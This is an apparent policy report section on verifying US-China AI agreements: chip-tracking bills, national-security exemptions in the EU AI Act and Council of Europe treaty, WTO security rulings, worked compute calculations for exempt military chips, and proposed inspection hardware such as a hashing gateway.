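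Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a buyer could bring chips back before the auditors arrived. The criticism seems right. The INF Treaty's short-notice inspections gave hosts much less time to hide anything than periodic audits might.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

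Nvidia already sells software, Fleet Intelligence, that lets a data centre's operator monitor its chips and can indicate which country they are in. Nvidia announced it in December 2025. It was optional when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it, and Nvidia said it contained no kill switch, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. Reber distinguishes tools that the owner installs from devices built into the chip, and Fleet Intelligence is the first kind. It could help an honest company prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced wider compliance programmes to oversee how customers buy, deploy and access its technology.

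By then the bill was close to becoming law. In July, Senate leaders planned to add it to the annual defence bill with two other measures against Chinese access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the measures, but they had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it. As of 5 December, no American law required AI chips to report their location.

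### Why China's answers differed

| | Audit inspections | End-use checks | Chip location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks whom** | An American regulator checks mainland and Hong Kong accounting firms | American officials visit Chinese buyers | American authorities or companies would check chips abroad |
| **Cost of refusing** | A trading ban on about $1.5 trillion of securities | Loss of American supplies for the company involved | Possible loss of chips that Washington already restricts and Beijing wants to replace |
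| **Equal rights for China** | On paper | No | No |
| **Can China examine the means of inspection?** | Largely: officials hand over the papers and attend interviews | Largely: an official goes along | Only in part: much of the chip's design is secret |

Reciprocity doesn't explain the difference very well. China's regulator stressed that the audit agreement gave it equal rights, but it had little use for them, since hardly any American firms audit companies listed in mainland China. China also allowed the end-use checks to resume without getting similar visits in the United States. It will apparently accept one-sided checks on its companies when refusing is expensive enough. It would be less willing to accept checks on its most powerful AI systems, since its military might depend on those systems.

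The consequences of refusing better explain China's different responses in 2022 and 2025. In 2022 China could keep its companies' access to American investors by opening their audit papers to inspection, and its companies could get off the Unverified List by allowing an inspection visit. In 2025 Nvidia could offer no such reward. The H20 was weaker than the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere, Washington had just shown that it could cut off supplies at any time, and Chinese buyers had alternatives, even if inferior ones. The new defence package would go further by banning sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, whatever checks Beijing accepted. It therefore offers no reward for cooperation unless Washington later uses its export controls as leverage in negotiations.

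Who controls the inspection also matters. Chinese officials knew which papers the American auditors had read, could sit in on the interviews, and could have ended the inspections at any point if they accepted the consequences. A chip, by contrast, runs day and night inside the buyer's own building, and only its designer fully knows what it can do. Soviet officials at Votkinsk also wanted to understand the American X-ray machine before they let anyone use it.

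The two episodes can't show which explanation matters more, because China had more to lose by refusing the check that it could also watch more closely. A chip whose design both countries could examine would help to separate the two explanations. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes publishing the full design of such monitoring hardware so that every party can check it. If Beijing still refused, it would seem more likely to be objecting to inspection itself, or to buying foreign chips.

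Neither episode put Chinese inspectors in an American building, so both are much better evidence of what China will accept under pressure than of what the United States would accept in return.

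## National-security exemptions in AI agreements

Governments have mostly exempted military and intelligence work from their binding rules on artificial intelligence. The two main examples are the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, opened for signature the same year. Neither provides for inspectors to enter data centres. But negotiators tend to borrow wording from earlier agreements, and the same exemptions in an inspection treaty could keep inspectors out of any building that a military shares with civilian customers.

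### Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Article 2(3), in the amended text given in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*, takes security work out of the law in three ways:

- The Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whoever they entrust with the work.
- It does not apply to AI systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".
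- It does not apply to systems kept off the EU market if people in the EU use their output exclusively for those purposes.

The exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries. The amendments of July 2026 changed other paragraphs of Article 2, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains how the Act applies to systems with both military and other uses. A company that sells one system to both armies and hospitals must comply with the Act, although the army can use the system without following the Act's rules. If an army lends a system to the police, the Act applies while the police use it for law enforcement.

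The national-security exemption depends on how a system is used, and the same chip could run exempt work in the morning and regulated work in the afternoon. An inspector would have to find out what a chip was doing to know whether they were allowed to check it.

Member states pushed for the broad version. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded military purposes but did not mention national security (Hoxtell 2025, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*). Minutes of the member states' closed meetings, obtained by Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*), show that in November 2022 the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Sweden, Finland and five other countries later backed France. A source in the European Parliament called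 the dispute one of the toughest battles of the negotiations and said Parliament had lost it.

The official defence of the EU AI Act's exemption for military and national-security uses is mainly legal. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act's preamble adds that public international law is a better framework for regulating military AI, and that security agencies have particular operational needs.

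Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the Act's exemption conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's top court. In 2020 the court held that the national-security exception to EU law covers only what governments do themselves. If a government makes private companies do part of the work, EU law applies and the court can review the measure.

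This disagreement matters for data centres because companies own most of them. If an inspection treaty followed the court's rule, an Amazon data centre would stay open to inspectors even while it ran jobs for an intelligence agency. The AI Act's wording would exempt those jobs.

Some lawyers expect the exemption to change little. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that national constitutions would still protect people. Vogiatzoglou points out that a supplier with both police and intelligence customers would need two versions of its product to benefit from the exemption, which may not be profitable. That argument wouldn't hold for frontier AI, because a cloud company could set aside a hall of chips for a military customer without building a second version of its product.

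### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its AI treaty requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 contains two security exemptions that work differently (Council of Europe, 2024).

Under Article 3(2), a member "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security, though it may choose to do so. The exemption is based on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions.

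Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty and attaches no such condition. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) traces this wording to the organisation's statute, which puts defence outside its remit. According to the report, other international law still covers military AI, and a system with both security and civilian uses stays under the treaty for its civilian uses.

A government can use the security exemption without announcing it. Article 3 requires each member to declare how it will deal with private companies, but it requires no declaration about security. Governments often classify their security programmes, as Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* observes, so outsiders would struggle to tell when a government is using the exemption.

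The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, and the Europeans refused. Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the talks, reports that American officials expected this to keep out governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, unless those governments accepted limits on their security agencies. The officials also didn't want democracies to use security as an excuse. But the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had no mandate from the member states to include national security, and the Americans eventually gave way.

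The American position is weak evidence that the United States would accept inspections. Under this treaty each government applies the rules to itself, so American intelligence agencies would have had new duties but no foreign inspections. The United States also successfully insisted that governments be free to decide whether to apply the treaty's detailed obligations to private companies. A government can therefore leave most frontier developers outside those obligations without citing national security.

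Critics objected more to the breadth of the security exemption than to its existence. A coalition of campaign groups asked negotiators to reject "blanket exemptions", according to ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs*. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly proposed narrower wording that would let governments restrict the treaty only for activities that were necessary to protect security or defence and complied with human rights law.

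The usual reply is that human rights law applies anyway. The European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025), its proposal that the EU join the treaty, stresses that governments must conduct exempt activities in line with that law. But Vogiatzoglou finds it hard to see why the AI treaty shouldn't cover national security when the European Convention on Human Rights already does.

The treaty had not taken effect by the autumn of 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government treaty record,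 lists 21 signatories and no other ratification. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

Both the AI Act and the treaty also exempt much research and development on unreleased systems. An AI inspection treaty would largely cover training runs, which happen before release, so its drafters would have to drop this exemption as well as narrow the one for national security.

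### Promises about military AI

Other international texts deal with military AI directly, but none is binding or provides for inspections. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. These countries promise, among other things, to review whether their systems are lawful, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each country decides for itself whether it has kept these promises.

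Each summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced a similar text. UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI more broadly mainly call for discussion and ask the secretary-general to collect governments' views.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **REAIM Call to Action**, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **Political Declaration**, 2023 | Launched it | Has not endorsed |
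| **UN resolution on autonomous weapons**, December 2023 | In favour | Abstained |
| **REAIM Blueprint for Action**, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| **UN resolution on AI in the military domain**, December 2024 | In favour | In favour |
| **REAIM Pathways to Action**, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

China supported the first summit's text, which was very general, but not the more detailed one from Seoul. The Seoul text called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that is unlikely to be why China refused, since Xi Jinping agreed to much the same principle with President Biden two months later. China may have been reluctant to join a process that American allies were leading.

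The Biden administration supported all five earlier texts in the table. But under President Trump, the United States voted against a new UN resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2025 and then declined to endorse the text at A Coruña.

These refusals are a bad sign for inspections. By February 2026, neither government would endorse even voluntary principles that let it judge its own conduct. But a voluntary text offers a government little in return for signing, because it provides no way to verify that a rival is keeping the same promises. A state could reject such a text and, without contradicting itself, accept a treaty that let it check its rival's compliance.

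### Three ways to draft an exemption

Negotiators who want to protect military secrets can choose among three methods, and the choice affects how much an inspector can learn.

One way to exempt national security is to exclude a whole field from the agreement, as the EU's AI Act does with military systems. The host country then has no duties in that field, so it never has to refuse an inspection there or explain a refusal. The parties can still disagree about what the excluded field covers.

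Under the second kind of exemption, the agreement covers everything, but a state can invoke national security in a particular case, as the United States can under its Additional Protocol with the IAEA. Other parties at least learn that the state has made a claim. If the agreement makes the state the sole judge of that claim, they can only complain.

The third is managed access, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It limits what inspectors see, but the host must still answer their question, using a different kind of evidence where secrecy requires it.

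Case-by-case claims depend heavily on who reviews them. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state protect its essential security interests in the arms trade. But the state has to show that departing from the normal rules is necessary, according to a passage on firearms rules from the Council of the European Union, and a court can then decide whether it has done so. No court has that kind of authority over the United States or China.

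### When a tribunal reviewed Russia's claim

A trade dispute between two hostile states, Russia and Ukraine, tested a more permissive clause. In 2016 Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods through Russia to Kazakhstan and other markets. Russia defended itself under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as a war or another emergency in international relations.

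Russia argued that it alone could judge whether the clause applied, so the WTO panel had no power to examine the matter. The United States, which joined the case as a third party, also argued that a panel could not review a security claim. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) the panel disagreed, and split the claim into parts:

1. The panel itself decides whether there was a war or emergency. It found that there had been one between Russia and Ukraine since 2014.
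2. The state largely defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith.
3. The state judges whether its action was necessary, as long as the action has some plausible connection to the emergency.

Russia won on the security claim. The ruling rejected the idea that a government can end a dispute just by invoking security, but it set a test that a government in a real conflict could pass quite easily.

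In December 2022 another WTO panel, ruling on a Chinese complaint about American steel and aluminium tariffs, found that the United States had not imposed them in a time of war or comparable emergency. The US government rejected the ruling and said it would keep the tariffs. It then appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had no members because the United States had been blocking new appointments, so the ruling never took effect. China also challenged American export controls on chips at the WTO in December 2022, and American officials replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security.

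The United States would probably resist an AI treaty tribunal that could rule on its national-security claims. China has willingly used such a tribunal to challenge American tariffs and chip controls, but it might object to one if inspectors were asking about a Chinese military data centre.

A tribunal would also have trouble with the evidence. The panel in the Russian case could rely on well-known public facts, including UN resolutions about the conflict, but outsiders would have no comparable facts about a row of computers. A tribunal could also be too slow. The Russian case took about two and a half years from complaint to ruling, while a training run may last three months. The chemical treaty's council has to decide within hours, but it rules on the accuser's request rather than the host's secrets.

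An AI treaty could make claims for national-security exemptions easier to review by listing conditions that outsiders can check. For example, it could let a host claim an exemption only for halls it had declared as military before inspectors asked to see them. A reviewer could confirm the date of the declaration without learning anything about the work inside.

### A data centre with 30,000 military chips

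Suppose a company runs a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and its government declares that 30,000 of them do military work. The treaty requires inspectors to look for any unauthorised training run of 10^26 operations or more. On the same assumptions as earlier, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the time the military chips need is

10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.

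The exempt part of this one building could do almost four training runs a year at the treaty's limit of 10^26 operations. A run the size of GPT-4's, at 2 × 10^25 operations, would take 19 days. If the treaty set its limit five times higher, at 5 × 10^26, a run at that limit would take about 16 months. The exempt part is therefore large enough for a training run that the treaty is supposed to catch, but too small to do the very largest runs quickly.

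**If the treaty excludes military work,** inspectors can count the 70,000 civilian chips and check their logs. They have no right to count the others, so they have only the host's word that there are 30,000. They could estimate the total from the building's power use. If that estimate were accurate to within 10%, the site could have 90,000 to 110,000 chips, of which 20,000 to 40,000 would be military. A run at the threshold would take 145 days with 20,000 chips and 72 days with 40,000.

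The host could also split a training run between the two halves of the building. The civilian chips could do 9 × 10^25 operations in 37 days, just under the threshold, with inspectors watching. An employee could then copy the unfinished model to the military side, where another 87 days of training would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Inspectors would have seen only the first part of the run, which was legal on its own.

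If the host may invoke security case by case, inspectors start with a right to see all 100,000 chips. The host might let them count the military chips and refuse only the logs, which would establish how many there are. Inspectors could also record each refusal, so if the host claimed exemptions for 10,000 chips in January and 30,000 in June, the other side would notice and could ask why. But as long as the host alone decides when security applies, inspectors can't see the logs, and the military chips still need only 96 days.

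If the treaty uses managed access, the host can hide what the military chips compute but still has to show that they didn't do a forbidden run. The cables may be the easiest evidence to show, because a large training run needs very fast links among all its chips. If the host divided the 30,000 chips into 30 groups of 1,000, with only slow connections between groups, one group alone would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26 operations. Inspectors could follow the cables and put seals or cameras on them without reading any military data.

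This evidence is limited because someone could reconnect the groups if the seals were weak, and because engineers are learning to train models across slower links. Some military work also needs a large, tightly connected cluster. The host would then have to offer something else, such as letting a device that both governments trust check its logs. Without an acceptable substitute, inspectors would learn about as much from managed access as from a case-by-case refusal.

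| Method | What inspectors can establish about the military chips | What they can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| **Excluded field** | A rough number, from power use | A run at the threshold in 72 to 145 days, or the second half of a civilian run |
| **Case-by-case claim** | The number, if the host allows a count, and a record of each refusal | A run at the threshold in about 96 days |
| **Managed access** | The number, and whether fast links join the chips | A run across slow links, or one after someone defeats the seals |

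The length of the inspection period also matters. In 90 days the military chips can do about 9.3 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26. If inspectors account for every chip-hour on the civilian side, they can therefore rule out a full run of that size at this site within those 90 days. A week later they no longer can, because the military chips alone could have reached the threshold. Inspectors also can't rule out a run that began before the inspection period or was moved from another site.

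Negotiators could limit how much computing power a government may exempt, whatever it uses the power for. A cap of 10^26 operations a year across all of a country's exempt chips would cover only about 7,900 H100s, or less than half a percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Neither military is likely to accept such a small quota. A larger one would be easier to agree on, but the governments would have to acknowledge openly how large a secret training run each would let the other do.

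## Proposed inspection schemes and how they protect secrets

Some proposals for AI inspections in the United States and China would let inspectors see a great deal, on the grounds that the danger from advanced AI justifies it. Others rely on equipment that confirms compliance while revealing as little as possible.

The most detailed of the intrusive proposals is a complete draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival.

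### The draft superintelligence treaty

The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. Its limits on training are far lower than the 10^26 operations that governments were converging on in 2024.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance approval and monitoring |
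| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

GPT-4 took about 20 times the maximum, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times.

Scher and colleagues propose that any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, be kept in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and register their types, serial numbers and connections, and would then need approval to move them. Scher and colleagues would leave smaller groups unmonitored because they calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

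Such low limits make inspection more intrusive. On the assumptions used earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do so in 25 minutes if it worked as one machine. To rule out a forbidden run over 90 days, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of that fleet's chip-hours.

The draft therefore needs continuous monitoring much like what Koopmanschap and Barten describe, including the rule that operators switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. The inspecting body could also slow the links between chips, so the chips could run finished models but not train new ones.

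The treaty also restricts research, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a legal training run of 10^24 operations could match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, which is more than GPT-4 used. To enforce these restrictions, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

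The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models seemed unlikely to speed up AI research much. That assumption now looks doubtful. By July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers were asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools. If finished models can do the research, inspectors will also need to know what people are asking those models to do, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive.

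### Who would inspect, and who could refuse

A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the inspections. It would answer to an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the agency's decisions.

Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to give the agency all its code and data. The United States and China would also send their own inspectors to the site to check that the code used only approved techniques, and either country's inspectors could withhold their written approval.

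The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But that decision needs consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a host can't block an inspection by itself. The veto is a serious flaw because the treaty is mainly meant to reassure these two countries about each other.

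The draft compensates with the threat that a country with credible evidence of forbidden work could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, a military strike. The council would review the action, but possibly only afterward.

The confidentiality rules conflict with the agency's duty to share information. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site, the agency must control and log access to sensitive files, and no country gets a model it didn't train unless the owner agrees. But the agency must also give Washington and Beijing all its information, unfiltered, for their own assessments. Taken literally, this requirement would send an American company's training code to the Chinese government. The code would be less valuable than it is today, because monitored runs could use only approved techniques, but it could still reveal how a company prepares its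 data.

Military and intelligence data centres would still be monitored, but foreign inspectors would have less physical access there and would rely more on automated equipment. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces may want no monitoring at all, and that different rules for different sites may look unfair. The limit is so low that a military site with 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in about a month, so the automated equipment would have to be very reliable.

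The draft also proposes a way to inspect Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Beijing might accept a similar arrangement for chip factories more readily than dealing directly with Taipei.

### Why both governments might sign

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. Their argument for why both might do so later runs like this:

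1. Superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, could kill everyone. Even a 10% chance of that should be enough to make a government want to prevent it.
2. No country can prevent it alone. If the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.
3. Each country will stop only if it can check that the other has stopped.
4. The treaty lets both countries check, gives them equal votes and allows members to go on buying and using AI chips. Nonmembers would generally be unable to buy them.

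Most of this depends on governments believing in the danger. A government that expects to control superintelligence, or thinks it is far off, would mainly see the drawbacks, which for the United States include giving up its lead. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the draft tries to make inspection acceptable by raising the value of restraint, but does fairly little to limit the secrets that inspections would reveal.

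Scher and colleagues also describe a slower route. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of very large training runs. The reports would not include weights or algorithms. The countries would also test inspection methods together before agreeing to any limits. These steps would reveal much less than the full treaty would, and both governments could take them without believing that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone.

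### Equipment that reveals less

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), focuses on reducing how much secret information inspections reveal. It proposes installing single-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. Such a device is easier to examine than a general-purpose computer because it has fewer places to hide an unwanted function. The report also proposes creating a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that could analyse sensitive information without disclosing it.

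According to the Oxford report, detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons are much less promising and would probably face severe political obstacles. A treaty based on the report's scheme would therefore cover activity in data centres but leave out most military uses of the results.

Baker and colleagues combine such equipment with older methods in six layers:

- security features built into AI chips
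- network taps
- analog sensors
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer, when complete, is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that a country that defeats one layer can still be caught by another. If three layers each had an independent 40% chance of detecting a secret training run, there would be a 78% chance that at least one detected it. Real layers would be less independent, since a country that trained its model in a hidden data centre would escape both the taps and the sensors.

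Having several layers would also let negotiators drop the one a country dislikes most. Security features in chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but they require trust in the supplier, and China already suspects American chips of containing backdoors. Ideal versions would also take two to five years to develop, according to a 2024 estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, who knew of no significant progress in the year or so after it. Engineers could instead add some taps and sensors to existing chips.

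Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but they may also be the hardest for Beijing to accept, because a foreign body would be encouraging Chinese citizens to report on their own government. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. An early agreement might therefore have to rely heavily on whistleblowers and interviews, despite the political difficulty.

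### One claim, from the cable to the answer

Suppose a treaty allows companies to run only models that have passed agreed safety tests, and a company claims that its data centre is running a tested model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that could help check this claim. The gateway design covers the first four steps below. The other two depend on the kind of jointly verified data centre the Oxford report proposes.

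1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world runs through the gateway. A user's question comes in through it, and the model's answer goes out.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as arbitrary connection numbers, and sends messages on a fixed schedule. Each country's device commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two numbers. Neither country can control the result.
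3. The gateway converts the contents of the messages into a hash, a short string of digits that works like a fingerprint. Changing one letter of a message produces a different hash, and nobody can calculate the message from the hash.
4. The inspecting country receives only the hashes. The company keeps the complete messages.
5. Later, inspectors choose some hashes at random. The company sends the matching messages and the tested model to the joint data centre, where a computer recalculates the hashes to confirm that the company hasn't altered the messages.
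6. The computer puts the recorded question to the tested model. If the model gives the recorded answer, the claim passes. The inspectors learn whether it passed, without seeing the question, the answer or the model.

Inspectors don't have to check every record. If a company misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handled.

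| | The company and its government | The inspecting country |
|---|---|---|
| **What it sees** | Its own data, and everything the gateway sends to inspectors | Hashes, and whether each check passed |
| **What stays hidden from it** | Which records inspectors will choose | Users' messages, training data, code and weights |
| **What it must trust** | That the joint data centre won't leak what it receives | That the joint data centre gives honest answers, and that the company's building has no other way to send data out |

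Neither country has to trust a gateway processor supplied by the other. A passive splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the company a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors. The inspecting country can monitor the company's components in the same way. This could help with China's fears of backdoors, because nobody would have to prove that a complicated chip has no hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues consider that very difficult to prove.

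Rerunning the model in step 6 can produce slightly different results, even for the same job, because AI chips round numbers as they calculate. A company caught with a mismatch could blame the rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that reproduces every rounding decision of an AI chip on an ordinary processor, so that a checker can demand an exact match.

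Another method would have the company supply a mathematical proof that it ran the model correctly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports cutting the time for such a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The method deals only with running an already trained model. It can't show whether the training was legal, which inspectors would need to know under most of the proposed treaties.

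The gateway has a similar gap, because traffic on the outer cables would not reveal a forbidden model that a company trained and kept inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest more taps on the cables between chips. Someone must also watch the building for unmonitored cables or radio links. This would closely resemble the portal monitoring at Votkinsk, with foreign inspectors watching the cables as well as the doors.

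### What engineers have built so far

By late 2026 engineers had begun testing parts of such systems. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns of declared jobs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which makes the project more informative than a demonstration run by the seller. The descriptions of both projects come from their builders.

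The gateway is at an earlier stage, and its complete design has not yet been tested in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Specialised switches have already done similar work at full speed, which makes the gap less worrying. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

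An article in Lawfare is more optimistic about confidential computing, a commercial technology that protects data from the owner of the machine processing it. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried it with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and the article argues that their approach could work at scale today. That may be true when a willing company deals with a friendly government. Two rivals would also have to trust the chipmaker, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with confidential computing.

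A rack holds a few dozen of these chips, but the gateway's designers want it to work at sites with 100,000 or more. None of these projects has put one rival's equipment in the other's data centre, so they have tested the engineering much more than whether rivals would accept the equipment.

### A paper from both countries

On 24 November 2026, American, Chinese and other researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on earlier cases of cooperation and examines how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. It discusses three approaches that could work together: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Of the methods described above, auditors and interviews roughly fit the first approach, cryptography the second, and taps and monitored data centres the third.

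The proposed methods differ in maturity, and Shih and colleagues say that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. They hope to support dialogue before more capable systems require more ambitious measures. Their agreement to treat verification as a shared technical problem is encouraging, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

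Some Chinese experts are interested in checks that keep secrets hidden. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that developers shouldn't be the only ones to hold records of what their models do. Dong writes that modern cryptography can prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This argument supports outside checks, but it is far from an endorsement of foreign inspectors.

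Developing these tools together would be less sensitive than using them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes verification as one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. Engineers from both countries could attack a test device in a laboratory without seeing any real model, and each side would learn how much information the device leaks before deciding whether to install it.

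### When better monitoring is also better spying

Daley doubts that better technology will simply make inspections easier to accept. The essay uses the example of a modest agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs and let inspectors monitor them. It would set no cap on AI, and both countries would benefit from warning of what the other is doing. Even so, the monitoring data could reveal a great deal.

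A series of yes-or-no reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A record of failed chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine such data with satellite pictures, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. The host also has to worry that its rival could store the data and analyse it again later with a more capable AI.

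Daley describes a feedback loop:

1. The host fears what its rival might infer, so it supplies less data.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the host is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

Better analysis can make the loop worse because it helps inspectors both detect cheating and discover other secrets in the same data. Advances in AI can also make a treaty's limits outdated, giving opponents another reason to demand more access.

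To slow the loop, Daley wants monitoring to have "filterability". The equipment itself should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than relying on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The host should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Independent teams should test how much leaks when inspectors ask many questions and combine the answers with other sources. Daley considers it unproven that any system could do all this against a hostile state. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks, but only in six narrow tasks, far short of a whole inspection system.

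The gateway meets part of this standard. Each check gives the inspectors a yes or no answer, so 3,200 checks can reveal at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is 2.5 billion times larger. Inspectors could not copy a model through these answers, even if they chose their checks cleverly. The host can also see every hash that leaves.

This calculation doesn't cover what inspectors would learn from the surroundings. They would know where the gateway is, how much traffic it has to handle and, unless the host disguises this, when the site is busy. They would also have seen the building while checking it for hidden exits. A military analyst could learn more from a few such facts than from a large file of random messages.

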